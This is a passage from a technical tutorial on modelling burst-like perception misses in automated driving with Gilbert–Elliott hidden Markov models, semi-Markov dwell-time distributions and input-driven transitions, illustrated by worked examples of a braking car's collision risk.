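*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example of gap filling. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses lead to a crash, so the car hits a vehicle it is already tracking only after 14 misses in a row. With the running example's parameters, the tracker reduces the share of frames without a report from 9.8% to 0.63%, which is how often the detector has missed the object in all of the last nine frames. The tracker's share would be below one in a billion if errors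 were independent. If a single detection restores the track, the remaining gaps average 3.7 frames, compared with 2.5 for the detector.

Delayed reporting is the purpose of an "m of n" rule, which confirms an object only when the detector has reported it in at least m of the last n frames. If false positives are independent and occur in 0.5% of frames, the chance of at least two in three given frames is only 0.0075%. (A reflection that lasts a second will still pass.) But the rule also rejects isolated correct detections, which are often the only ones available in a degraded period:

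| The car brakes after | Independent errors | Hidden (Gilbert–Elliott) |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 8.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0046 |
| Two reports within three frames | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.030 |

With independent errors, the confirmation rule appears to add almost no risk, since the collision probability stays near 2 in a million. In the hidden-state model, the rule raises that probability from 1 in 220 to 1 in 33.

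After either kind of processing, the output no longer follows a Gilbert–Elliott model. Whether the tracker reports an object depends on several past frames, so its errors are not independent even when the hidden condition is known. Engineers must therefore decide whether the error model should include the tracker.

For simple tracking rules, the error model works well if it ends before the tracker. The verification model then includes the tracker as ordinary software with a small memory. For a "two of three" rule, the tracker has to remember only whether the last report came one frame ago, two frames ago or earlier, which at most triples the number of states. Engineers can also change the rule without refitting the error model. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of substitution for simulation,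 where an error model replaces a laser-scan detector and passes its output to the next component in the same format.

More elaborate trackers are harder to include. The radar tracker in *A New Formulation of IPDAF for Tracking in Clutter* (Dezert, Li and Li, 1999) has its own hidden Markov state, which represents whether the sensor can currently perceive the target. It may be unable to because the target is out of sight or the sensor is down. After each scan, the tracker uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the target is perceivable, and it can drop the track when this probability falls below a threshold. With the paper's simulation settings, a track at the confirmation threshold of 0.9 falls below the termination threshold after two empty scans. The probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so a finite model has to round it, and a tracker following many objects has a separate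 probability for each.

In such cases, it is more practical to end the error model after the tracker, as Piazzoni and colleagues did in 2023 when they modelled Apollo's entire perception system. However, every change to the tracker then requires a new log and a new fit, and the hidden states must also account for the tracker's memory. Engineers need to record the perception log at whichever boundary they choose. If they fit the error model to tracked output and then add the tracker to the verification model, they count the tracker's gap filling twice and make the car look safer than it is.

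## Estimating a hidden Markov error model from labelled logs

A perception log records what the detector reported and what was really there, but not the hidden condition. Engineers must first decide which frames count as misses, then infer p, r, e_G and e_B from the misses and detections alone.

### Turning a log into sequences

In a typical log, human annotators have drawn a box around every real object. A matching algorithm compares these boxes with the detector's boxes in each frame and pairs each detection with at most one object. An unmatched object counts as a miss. Annotators also give each object the same identity in every frame, so each object yields one sequence of zeros (detections) and ones (misses). Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show an example from the public driving dataset KITTI in which a laser-based detector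 missed a distant car for three frames and then detected it again, giving the sequence 0 1 1 1 0. The likely causes were the distance and the car's black surfaces, which absorb laser light.

The algorithm needs a limit on how far apart a matched pair may be. One common measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the detector places a four-metre car one metre too far forward. The boxes share three metres of length and cover five, so their intersection over union is 0.6. This is a detection at the threshold of 0.3 that Motro and Ghosh used for their main results. They also reported results at the KITTI benchmark's threshold of 0.7, where it is a miss. A detector that misplaces a car in one frame will probably misplace it in the next, so the stricter threshold can add whole runs of misses and change r as well as the error rates.

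A loose limit has the opposite problem, because it can count a miss as a detection. With the 10-metre limit that Piazzoni and colleagues use, a false positive eight metres from a missed pedestrian could be matched to that pedestrian. They warn that every choice made in matching alters the error model. The limit should depend on how the controller uses the report. For the braking car, a report counts as a detection if it would trigger the brakes.

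Sequences from different objects should stay separate. Joining them end to end would create transitions between the last frame of one pedestrian and the first frame of another.

### The likelihood of one sequence

The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded sequence, and fitting means finding the parameters that make it as large as possible. A sequence of 100 frames has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories of the hidden condition, too many to add up one by one. The forward algorithm avoids this by keeping only two numbers per frame. Let a_G be the probability of all outcomes so far together with a clear condition now, and a_B the same with a degraded condition. Each new frame changes them to

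new a_G = [a_G(1 − p) + a_B r] × (probability of the outcome if clear)

new a_B = [a_G p + a_B(1 − r)] × (probability of the outcome if degraded)

A miss has probability e_G in state G and e_B in state B, and a detection has probability 1 − e_G or 1 − e_B. After the last frame, the likelihood is a_G + a_B. For a sequence of only misses, these steps are the same multiplications by M that gave the braking car's collision probability.

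The two numbers shrink with every frame and soon become too small for a computer to store. Software therefore rescales them to sum to one after each frame and adds up the logarithms of the scaling factors. If the sequences in a log are independent, the log-likelihood of the log is the sum of their log-likelihoods.

### One Baum–Welch update

If the log showed the condition in every frame, estimation would only require counting. The Baum–Welch algorithm replaces the unknown counts with their expected values under the current parameters, computes new parameters from them, and repeats. It is expectation-maximisation, a general method for data with missing parts, applied to hidden Markov models.

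The expected counts depend on later outcomes as well as earlier ones, so the algorithm also makes a backward pass. Let b_G and b_B be the probabilities of all later outcomes given that the current condition is clear or degraded, respectively. The probability that a frame was degraded, given the whole sequence, is a_B b_B divided by the likelihood.

In this example, the sequence is detection, miss, miss, detection, and the starting guesses are p = r = 0.2, e_G = 0.1 and e_B = 0.8. The first frame is equally likely to be clear or degraded.

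| Frame | Outcome | a_G | a_B | b_G | b_B | Probability degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | detection | 0.4500 | 0.1000 | 0.0465 | 0.1513 | 0.42 |
| 2 | miss | 0.0380 | 0.1360 | 0.1152 | 0.2328 | 0.88 |
| 3 | miss | 0.0058 | 0.0931 | 0.7600 | 0.3400 | 0.88 |
| 4 | detection | 0.0209 | 0.0151 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

The likelihood is 0.0209 + 0.0151 = 0.0360. The last column adds up to 2.60 expected degraded frames, of which 1.76 are misses. The remaining 1.40 frames are clear, and 0.24 of them are misses. This gives new error rates:

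e_B = 1.76/2.60 = 0.68;  e_G = 0.24/1.40 = 0.17

For p, the algorithm needs the expected number of moves from clear to degraded. Between two neighbouring frames, this is

a_G × p × (probability of the next outcome if degraded) × (next b_B) / likelihood

The three pairs of consecutive frames contribute 0.4651, 0.0574 and 0.0064 expected moves from clear to degraded, or 0.529 in total. Only the first three frames have a successor, and the expected number of clear frames among them is 0.823, so the new p is 0.529/0.823 = 0.64. Because this sequence is the same forwards and backwards, the expected number of moves back to clear is also 0.529. The expected number of degraded frames among the first three is 2.18, so the new r is 0.529/2.18 = 0.24.

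With these values, the likelihood doubles to 0.073. Every update raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. Four frames are too few to justify an estimate of 0.64 for p, and a real fit adds up the expected counts over all sequences before dividing.

### When the state is visible

Piazzoni and colleagues describe their detection model as a hidden Markov model, but the log directly records its two states, "detected" and "missed". They could therefore estimate each transition probability without starting guesses or iteration, by counting the transitions from one state to a given next state and dividing by all transitions from the first state. In the four-frame sequence above, one miss precedes a miss and the other precedes a detection, so the estimated chance of a miss after a miss is 1/2.

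Counting also works for a truly hidden-state model if another instrument, such as a visibility sensor, recorded the condition. Engineers can then estimate p and r by counting transitions between clear and degraded conditions, and estimate the error rates by counting misses within each condition.

Even counting becomes unreliable when the counts are small. Piazzoni and colleagues had few or no examples for some combinations of position and visibility, so they pulled the estimates towards the averages of neighbouring zones, more strongly where data were scarcer. Another approach is to use a single input-driven HMM, as Listo Zec (2017) did for sensor errors in *Probabilistic Modelling of Sensors in Autonomous Vehicles*.

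### Fitting from the frequencies of short patterns

Moment methods avoid iteration by matching a few frequencies in the log to their formulas under the model. Gilbert gave the first one for this model in *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel*. It uses the miss rate a, the chance b of a miss after a miss, and a third number, c. To find c, take all cases in which two frames with one frame between them are both misses, and compute how often the middle frame is a miss too. If e_G = 0, then

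1 − r = (ac − b²)/(2ac − b(a + c));  e_B = b/(1 − r);  p = ar/(e_B − a)

This method can fail badly when the clear condition produces even a few misses. For the braking car, a = 0.098, b = 0.601 and c = 0.790. Gilbert's formulas correctly give e_B = 0.80, but they give r = 0.25 instead of 0.09 because they count isolated misses in the clear condition as very short degraded periods. The fitted model's collision probability is 0.0010, the same as the observed Markov model's, so it loses the benefit of including a hidden condition.

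Gilbert also suggested setting e_B to one half, which makes 1 − r equal to 2b and avoids measuring c. For the braking car, 2b is 1.2, which is not a valid probability. His full method can also produce impossible values on short records. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld (2008) point out in *The Gilbert-Elliott Model for Packet Loss in Real Time Services* that Baum–Welch works better on such records.

The four-parameter model needs four frequencies. In the braking car, the miss rate m is 0.098, two neighbouring frames are both misses with probability 0.0589, two frames with one between them are both misses with probability 0.0540, and three in a row are misses with probability 0.0426. From these we compute

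v₁ = 0.0589 − m² = 0.0493

v₂ = 0.0540 − m² = 0.0444

v₃ = 0.0426 − m(2 × 0.0589 + 0.0540) + 2m³ = 0.0277

Under the model, v₂/v₁ equals 1 − p − r, which is 0.9 here. The distances of the two error rates from the average, e_B − m and m − e_G, multiply to v₁²/v₂ = 0.0548 and differ by v₃/v₂ = 0.624. They are therefore 0.702 and 0.078, so e_B = 0.8 and e_G = 0.02. The degraded share is 0.078/(0.702 + 0.078) = 0.1, and since p + r = 0.1, p is 0.01 and r is 0.09.

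The method recovers all four parameters when the frequencies are exact. Frequencies from a real log are noisy, and dividing by a small v₂ magnifies the noise, so the results are better used as starting guesses for Baum–Welch.

Haßlinger and Hohlfeld fitted the model over much longer stretches. They used recorded internet traffic to simulate packet losses at an overloaded link, and counted the losses in windows of 1 to 100,000 packets. For each window size, they divided the standard deviation of the count by its mean. They then chose the parameters that made the model's formula for this ratio best fit the measured values. The ratio falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the window size if losses are independent, but bursts keep it high until the windows are longer than the bursts.

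For a record with 0.7% losses, the estimated length of the bad state depended heavily on which parameters were free:

| Model | Mean bad period (packets) | Mean squared error of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| e_G = 0, e_B = 1 | 24 | 0.98 |
| e_G = 0, e_B free | 91 | 0.20 |
| Both error rates free | 123 | 0.18 |

Freeing e_B changed the fit substantially, but freeing e_G had very little effect. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld's first checks suggested that classical methods matched the lengths of loss runs better than their window method did. Run lengths matter most for a collision that requires ten misses in a row, so the window method is more useful for checking that a fitted model has enough long-term memory than for fitting it.

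### What the data can determine

Freeing e_G gains little because the variance of a count depends only on the miss rate and on how often pairs of frames are both misses. By the formula for P(both miss), these pair frequencies depend on only three numbers, m, 1 − p − r and (e_B − m)(m − e_G), which are too few to determine the model's four parameters.

This gap in the data can matter a good deal for safety. The two models below have identical pair frequencies at every distance:

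| | Braking car | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.01 | 0.0063 |
| r | 0.09 | 0.0937 |
| e_G | 0.02 | 0.037 |
| e_B | 0.8 | 1 |
| Miss rate | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Two misses in a row | 0.0589 | 0.0589 |
| Three misses in a row | 0.0426 | 0.0523 |
| Ten misses in a row (collision) | 0.0046 | 0.026 |

Under the alternative model, 1 encounter in 38 ends in a crash, compared with 1 in 220 under the other. Both models fit the miss rate and the correlations equally well, so an engineer who checks only those could not tell which model is better.

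*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that the frequencies of three consecutive outcomes determine the transition probabilities and the output distributions, given conditions such as distinct outputs in each state. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015) states that fewer than three consecutive outcomes are not enough.

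Swapping the names of the two conditions, so that p swaps with r and e_G with e_B, leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged, so even a longer log can't settle which condition is which. Engineers usually call the one with the higher miss rate "degraded". They need to apply this rule to every fit before averaging the results, since otherwise they may average one fit's r with another's p.

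If e_G = e_B, the outcomes contain no information about the condition, so p and r cannot be estimated. *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* (Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet, 2021) studies how estimation deteriorates as a two-state model approaches this case. Estimation also deteriorates when one condition almost never occurs or almost never ends, or when p + r is close to 1. In the paper's worst-case bounds, halving the difference between the error rates multiplies the number of frames needed to estimate p and r to a given accuracy by between 16 and 64.

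### Starting points and the number of conditions

Baum–Welch can stop at a local maximum, where small parameter changes lower the likelihood but a distant set of parameters would raise it. If the two error rates start out equal, every update keeps them equal, and if p starts at zero, it stays there. The standard precaution is to run the fit from many random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, used 150 starting points for each fit.

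Running expectation-maximisation from more starting points does not help if the log contains too little information. Earlier experiments found that the method performed poorly when the states had similar output distributions. Abraham and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data, since no other method could reliably recover the parameters in those cases either.

Adding a third hidden condition never lowers the best achievable likelihood, so engineers need another way to decide whether to add one. They can use the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion (AIC or BIC), both of which penalise extra parameters. The penalty per parameter is 2 in AIC and the logarithm of the number of observations in BIC, which is larger for any sizeable log.

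Pohle and colleagues tested these criteria on simulated animal movements. Each dataset had 5,000 observations generated from two true states, but most also had a feature that the fitted models left out. The table shows how often each criterion chose two states.

| Ignored feature | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% |
| Animals differ from one another | 3% | 79% |
| Dwell times are not geometric | 0% | 0% |
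| Observations are correlated within a state | 0% | 5% |

Driving logs probably cover drives that differ from one another, include fog and parked vans that last for different lengths of time, and contain neighbouring images that are nearly the same. So if BIC selects a model with three hidden states, that is weak evidence for three physical causes.

The criteria can also select too few states. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) simulated datasets of 10,731 observations each from an eight-state model of article edits. AIC selected the right number of states in 46% of cases, while BIC always selected too few.

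For verification, an extra state is acceptable if it improves the prediction of miss runs on held-out logs, even if it has no physical meaning. Pohle and colleagues take the same view of forecasting, where a better fit matters more than the true number of states. They see a problem when researchers interpret the states, as an engineer would by naming a third state "fog".

### Short tracks, missing labels and mixed drives

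Most objects stay in view only briefly. Motro and Ghosh's test scenes contain 281 vehicles with 8,307 annotations, or about 30 labelled frames per vehicle. Many degraded periods will therefore start before the track or end after it. Longer periods are more likely to be cut off, so in 30-frame tracks from the braking-car model, the degraded periods that lie entirely inside a track average 6.6 frames, compared with a true mean of 11.1. Using 6.6 frames to set r, with the degraded share and error rates unchanged, would nearly halve the computed collision probability.

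The forward algorithm correctly handles degraded periods that are cut off at the last frame, because it allows for either condition there and does not assume that the period has ended. But it cannot correct for how tracks begin. If the objects treated as ground truth come from the detector's own tracker, each track starts with a detection. The log then omits pedestrians whom the detector never reports, who are the ones the braking car hits.

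Annotators often label only some of the frames. The nuScenes scenes that Piazzoni and colleagues used have two labelled frames per second. If annotators labelled every fifth frame of the braking car's log, 58% of miss runs would fall entirely between labels. The overall miss rate would be unaffected, but the fitted transition probabilities would describe half-second steps. The fitted r would be 0.37. Dividing it by five to get a per-frame value gives 0.074, which is too low because the condition can change more than once between labels. The correct conversion takes the fifth root of 1 − p − r and keeps the degraded share fixed. Alternatively, the forward algorithm can run at the full frame rate and leave out the outcome probability in unlabelled frames.

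Labels can also be wrong. In one of Motro and Ghosh's examples, the detector found a real vehicle that the annotators had overlooked, so its correct report counted as a false one. The effect of label errors on miss runs depends on whether the errors are isolated. If a random 2% of the misses in the braking car's log appear as detections, the estimate of e_B falls from 0.8 to 0.784 and the calculated collision probability drops by 18%. If an annotator labels a poster as a pedestrian for 40 frames and the detector correctly ignores it, the log contains a false run of 40 misses, which can distort r in a small dataset.

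Pooling drives with different miss rates makes misses look correlated over time, even if they are independent within each drive. Suppose half the frames come from a sunny drive with a 2% miss rate and half from a rainy one with a 17.6% miss rate, and neither drive has bursts. The pooled miss rate is 9.8%, and measured against that rate, misses within a drive are correlated however far apart they are. A two-condition model fitted to the pooled data would treat each drive as one long clear or degraded period. Fitting the drives separately first would reveal the difference in their miss rates.

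### Degraded periods are the sample size for r

Each degraded period provides one observation of how long such periods last. If a log contains n complete periods and we know where each one starts and ends, the estimate of r is n divided by the total number of degraded frames. Its standard error is approximately

r × √((1 − r)/n)

| | 20 periods | 900 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Frames needed, on average | 2,220 | 100,000 |
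| Standard error of r | 0.019 | 0.0029 |
| 95% range for r | 0.052 to 0.128 | 0.084 to 0.096 |
| Resulting collision probability | 0.0031 to 0.0066 | 0.0043 to 0.0049 |

The last row varies r and keeps the other figures fixed, including the 10% share of degraded frames. A model checker can use the range for r directly, as an interval. Recording at 20 frames per second would double the number of frames but add no degraded periods, so the relative error of r from 20 periods would stay at about 21% or 22%.

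For cut-off tracks, n is the number of periods that end inside a track. If the vehicles in Motro and Ghosh's test scenes followed the braking-car parameters, the 8,307 annotations would contain only about 72 such periods. The standard error of r would then be 0.010 at best, and larger in practice because fitting the model also requires inferring where each period ends.

The precision of the e_B estimate depends on the number of degraded frames. Twenty periods contain about 222, which gives a standard error of 0.027 if misses are independent within a period. Even this small error matters, because a collision requires ten misses and its probability therefore depends on the tenth power of e_B. Across the 95% range for e_B, from 0.75 to 0.85, the collision probability varies by a factor of 3.7. This is more than the uncertainty from r, and near-identical frames would increase it further.

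Sequences from objects seen together can be dependent. Twenty pedestrians in the same fog bank yield 20 sequences but only one observation of how long fog lasts, so using n = 20 in the formula overstates the sample size. It is safer to count separate episodes, and engineers who estimate the uncertainty by resampling should draw whole drives rather than single tracks.

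## How long outages last: geometric durations and semi-Markov models

Every calculation so far has assumed that the lengths of degraded periods follow a geometric distribution, but many real outages do not fit this assumption. A model can have the right miss rate and average outage length and still give a badly wrong probability for long outages.

### A constant chance of ending

In the Gilbert–Elliott model, a clear frame follows a degraded one with probability r, however long the degraded period has already lasted. A period therefore lasts more than k frames with probability (1 − r)^k. If it has already lasted more than j frames, the probability that it goes on for more than k further frames is

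(1 − r)^(j+k) / (1 − r)^j = (1 − r)^k

If a Markov chain has a fixed probability of staying in a state, the distribution of the time remaining in that state doesn't depend on how long the chain has already been there. The geometric distribution is the only distribution over whole numbers of frames with this property, so the chain's dwell times in that state are geometric.

For the braking car, with r = 0.09, the most common length of a degraded period is one frame (9% of periods), and about half end within eight frames. The standard deviation is 10.6 frames, almost as large as the mean of 11.1. A period that has already lasted a minute still lasts another 11.1 frames on average.

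Some outages could behave like this. If parked cars hide the pavement, and each further parking space is taken with the same probability however long the row already is, then the length of the row is geometric. By contrast, a 280-metre tunnel takes 200 frames at 14 metres per second, so the chance of leaving it is zero for the first 199 frames and one at the 200th. Low sun on one stretch of road is similar, but its duration is less predictable because the glare ends at the next bend and the time to get there varies with traffic.

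With fog, the chance of ending falls over time. A wisp lasts a second and a fog bank may last an hour, so the longer the fog has lasted, the more likely it is to be a bank. The same happens in any mixture of geometric outages with different average lengths, even though each kind on its own has a constant chance of ending. (If a map shows the tunnel or a sensor measures the fog, an input-driven HMM can use that information directly.)

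*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the public driving dataset Argoverse 2 in which the detector BEVFusion missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames. With the braking car's r, about 3 in 10 million degraded periods would last longer than that. This one example was picked for illustration, so it can't show how common such outages are, but it suggests a mechanism. Both vehicles slowed and eventually stopped, and a stationary car keeps taking nearly the same picture, so the detector may keep making the same error.

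### Satellite links: a field that measured the durations

Engineers who design satellite reception for cars face a similar problem, because buildings and trees block the signal for a while as the car passes. Early models switched between a good and a bad state with fixed probabilities, but the resulting state durations did not match measurements.

In 2009 and 2010, engineers drove a van and two city buses around Erlangen, Germany, with satellite navigation receivers. They used signal strength to mark each stretch of road as good or bad, then compared several models with the records. For city roads where two satellites were blocked at once, an ordinary Markov model reproduced the share of blocked road exactly and the mean blockage length almost exactly. But it predicted too many blockages between 1 and 100 metres long and too few longer ones. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm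 of the length follows a bell curve, matched the measurements well with only two parameters per state.

In *Semi-Markov multistate modeling of the land mobile propagation channel for geostationary satellites*, Bråten and Tjelta (2002) had already fitted log-normal durations to shadowed and blocked stretches. Durations in open areas followed a power law, which has an even heavier tail. In an edition it has since replaced, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2016) recommended log-normal durations for both the good and the bad state. The ITU model measures durations in metres of road, which makes sense when the obstacles stand still and the car's speed varies.

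In packet radio, a model with geometric outage durations can underestimate or overestimate the risk of a long outage. *Survival-Time Risk Beyond Low-Order Channel Models* tests the observed Markov model, in which the lengths of runs of losses are geometrically distributed. On a simulated channel with slow shadowing and 1% loss, the model underestimated the risk of a 16-slot outage by a factor of up to 68. Adding one more slot of memory still left the estimate too low by a factor of 19. In one case of simulated fading without shadowing, the model overestimated the risk by a factor of 1.7, because the chance that a run continued fell as the run grew longer. On 171 measured radio links, the model underestimated the risk on 64%, by a factor of up to 12.

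Satellite engineers could measure how long each state lasted because they could read the state from signal strength. A perception log records only misses and detections, so testing whether degraded periods have geometric durations requires either a separate instrument, such as a visibility sensor, or a hidden-state model that allows other duration distributions.

### Hidden semi-Markov models

A hidden semi-Markov model allows any distribution of dwell times. When the hidden condition changes, the model draws a duration from the new condition's own distribution, keeps that condition for that many frames, and then moves to a different one. Misses still depend on the current condition. With two conditions, the model alternates between them, so it consists of two duration distributions and the error rates e_G and e_B.

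Ferguson introduced the model in 1980 for speech recognition, where the length of a sound carries information, and Rabiner's 1989 tutorial on HMMs covers part of his method. Yu (2009), in *Hidden semi-Markov models*, reviews later versions and their computing costs. The forward algorithm now has to consider when the current period began as well as which condition holds. For M conditions and a longest possible period of D frames, Yu's formulas give these approximate numbers of operations per frame:

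| Method | Operations per frame | M = 2, D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HMM | M² | 4 |
| Ferguson's algorithm | M² + MD + MD² | 80,404 |
| Tracking the time since the period began | MD + M²D | 1,200 |
| Tracking the time until the period ends | M² + MD | 404 |

The last method, which Yu and Kobayashi published in 2003, takes little computation because the remaining time counts down by one each frame, and the model can branch only when the count runs out. An hour of driving at ten frames a second would take about 15 million operations per pass through the log, which is trivial for a modern computer.

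Limited data is a bigger obstacle. A free-form distribution has a separate probability for every length, so a maximum of 200 frames means 199 free parameters per condition, too many to determine from a log with 20 degraded periods. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) compares this option with two simpler families, both shifted so that the shortest period is one frame. The Poisson needs one parameter per condition and the negative binomial needs two. The negative binomial is useful for testing whether durations are geometric because it becomes geometric when its shape parameter is 1. A fitted shape well above 1 suggests that outages have a typical length, while one well below 1 suggests a mixture of short and long outages.

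Engineers also need to specify how the fitting software treats cut-off tracks. Yu notes that most published work assumes that the first period starts at the first observation and the last period ends at the last observation. This assumption is wrong for a pedestrian who comes into view in the middle of a fog bank.

### Splitting the degraded condition into sub-states

A semi-Markov process is generally not a Markov chain, as *Hidden semi-Markov models with inhomogeneous state dwell-time distributions* (2024) points out, because the chance of a change depends on how long the condition has lasted. A probabilistic model checker needs that elapsed time in the state. A frame counter records it directly, but splitting "degraded" into a few sub-states with fixed transition probabilities takes less computation. The sub-states all have the same miss rate e_B, so the split affects only how long the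 degraded period lasts.

The resulting durations follow a phase-type distribution, which is the distribution of the time a finite Markov process takes to reach an absorbing state (Bladt and Yslas, 2021, *Heavy-tailed phase-type distributions*). Their process runs in continuous time, but the same definition works frame by frame. Here the sub-states are the phases, and reaching the clear condition ends the period.

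To model outages whose lengths cluster around a typical value, the sub-states are arranged in a chain. The car enters the first sub-state, moves to the next with probability q in each frame, and leaves the last for the clear condition with the same probability. With n sub-states, the mean length μ is n/q and the variance is μ²/n − μ. Four sub-states with q = 0.36 give the braking car's mean of 11.1 frames, but with a standard deviation of 4.4 frames instead of 10.6. More regular outages need more sub-states. The 200-frame tunnel needs 67 for a standard deviation of 20 frames, and 200 for a fixed length.

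For a heavy tail, the sub-states stand side by side, and the car enters one of them at random. Suppose 90% of degraded periods have a mean of 5 frames and 10% have a mean of 66. The overall mean is again 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 66 = 11.1. The hidden chain then has three states:

| From \ to | Clear | Degraded, short | Degraded, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Degraded, short | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
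| Degraded, long | 0.015 | 0 | 0.985 |

In this model, a degraded period that has just begun has a 0.18 chance of ending in the next frame. After 20 frames, that chance is 0.04, because most of the short periods have already ended.

This is also an ordinary three-state HMM in which two states share a miss rate, so Baum–Welch can fit it. Pohle and colleagues found that AIC and BIC chose too many states when the true dwell times were not geometric, because the extra states reproduced the durations in the same way.

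A third layout, as in *Flexible estimation of the state dwell-time distribution in hidden semi-Markov models* (2021), lets short durations follow any distribution and gives long ones a geometric tail. Each of the first few frames of a period has its own sub-state, with its own probability of ending the period, and the last sub-state repeats until the period ends. This layout suits logs with many short periods and few long ones.

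If the clear condition stays a single state, the extra sub-states multiply the size of the model by at most the following factors, before the model checker removes combinations that can never occur:

| Degraded periods | Sub-states | Hidden states in total | Size relative to Gilbert–Elliott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two parallel sub-states | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chain of four | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
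| Exactly 20 frames | 20 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Free-form, up to 200 frames | 200 | 201 | 100.5 |

If several objects have their own conditions, their numbers of hidden states multiply. Three independent obstructions with five hidden states each have 125 joint states, compared with eight if each has two. Engineers therefore want as few sub-states as possible, but finding the minimum for a given distribution is hard. According to *A Non-convex Optimization Approach of Searching Algebraic Degree Phase-type Representations* (2024), researchers have often settled for studying easier properties of these distributions.

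Any distribution built from finitely many sub-states has a tail that eventually shrinks at least as fast as a geometric one. Log-normal and power-law tails shrink more slowly, so sub-states can imitate them only up to some length. *Inhomogeneous phase–type distributions and heavy tails* (2018) notes that power-law tails need many sub-states and that the fit in the tail is still poor. This limitation matters less for a property such as "collision within 100 frames", because the model only has to match the distribution over those 100 frames and the chance of starting inside a very long period, which depends on the rest of the tail.

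### Periods longer than 50 frames

The three distributions below have the same mean, and in all of them 10% of frames are degraded. The error rates are those of the braking car.

| | Chain of four | Geometric | Short and long mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean period (frames) | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Longer than 10 frames | 0.487 | 0.389 | 0.182 |
| Longer than 20 frames | 0.037 | 0.152 | 0.084 |
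| Longer than 50 frames | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 0.047 |
| Ten misses in a row (collision) | 0.0028 | 0.0046 | 0.0062 |

Under the geometric model, the probability that an outage lasts more than 50 frames is 0.91⁵⁰ = 0.009. In the mixture, almost no short outages last that long, so the probability is about 0.1 × (65/66)⁵⁰ = 0.047, about five times as high.

The braking car's own risk changes much less, by a factor of 2.2 between the chain and the mixture. Fewer of the mixture's degraded periods exceed ten frames, but the risk is highest for the mixture because the pedestrian appears at a random moment, which is more likely to fall within a long period than a short one. Long periods are 10% of the mixture's degraded periods but contain 59% of its degraded frames.

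The distribution matters far more for a system that tolerates short outages but not long ones. Suppose the same car follows its lane by camera and, when vision is degraded, steers from wheel speed and its last known position. It can do this for five seconds, or 50 frames, before it drifts too far. A new degraded period starts every 111 frames on average, or 324 times an hour. The car exceeds the five-second limit 2.9 times an hour with geometric periods, 15 times an hour with the mixture, and about once in 3,900 hours with the chain.

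The choice of distribution also affects which remedy looks worthwhile. If engineers improve the steering so that it can bridge outages of up to ten seconds, the geometric model predicts that failures will fall by a factor of 110, to one every 38 hours. The mixture predicts that they will only halve, to seven an hour. If the mixture is right, slowing down or stopping during a long outage would help more than bridging it for longer.

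These figures apply when the degraded period itself causes the failure. A tracker that recovers after a single detection is much safer, because the detector still finds the object in one in five degraded frames. The chance of 50 misses in 50 degraded frames is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000.

If periods average 11.1 frames, the probability that one exceeds 50 frames can be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. The upper limit occurs when 20% of periods last 51 frames and the rest last one. Making the long periods longer can lower this probability, because they must then be rarer to keep the same mean. If the long periods in the mixture averaged 200 frames instead of 66, they could make up only 3% of periods, and the probability of exceeding 50 frames would fall from 0.047 to 0.024. *Survival-Time Risk Beyond Low-Order Channel Models* describes the same trade-off for packet losses, where the channel with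 the most persistent losses is not always the most dangerous.

Telling these distributions apart requires many degraded periods. Even if the mixture is correct, a log with 20 periods has a 38% chance of containing none longer than 50 frames. In 900 periods, which take just under three hours of driving, the geometric model predicts about 8 longer than 50 frames and the mixture about 42. This difference would be clear if a visibility sensor recorded each period, but it is much harder to detect from a log of misses and detections alone. After a long run of misses, the chance of another miss levels off at 0.73 in the geometric model and 0.79 in the mixture, and a geometric model could also reach 0.79 if the fit raised e_B from 0.8 to 0.87.

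## Letting distance, occlusion and weather drive the hidden condition

In every model so far, p and r are the same on an open road at noon as on a street lined with parked vans at dusk. But many perception logs contain measurements that help predict when a degraded period will start or end. An input-driven HMM uses these measurements, called inputs, to recalculate p and r in every frame.

Recent tests suggest that weather, occlusion and distance all matter as inputs. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), fog density and the sun's height above the horizon affected detection more than any other weather setting. A parked car that partly hid a stop sign delayed recognition of the sign even in ideal weather. Average scores can hide the effect of distance. In a daylight comparison of pedestrian recognition from *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025),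 the network ConvNeXt-V2 had the higher average precision, but Mask2Former gave steadier results within 50 metres.

### Transition probabilities as functions of inputs

Bengio and Frasconi, in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, introduced the model in the mid-1990s. They gave each hidden state a small neural network that turns the current inputs into one score for each possible next state. A softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which yields probabilities. Most later models replace the network with a weighted sum of the inputs, so that

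P(next condition is j, given condition i) = exp(w_ij · x) / sum over k of exp(w_ik · x)

Here x is the list of inputs, including a constant 1, and w_ij is a list of weights. *Fast and scalable inference in hidden Markov models with Gaussian fields* (2026) still describes this as the usual choice. With two conditions and one input, it reduces to a logistic curve:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

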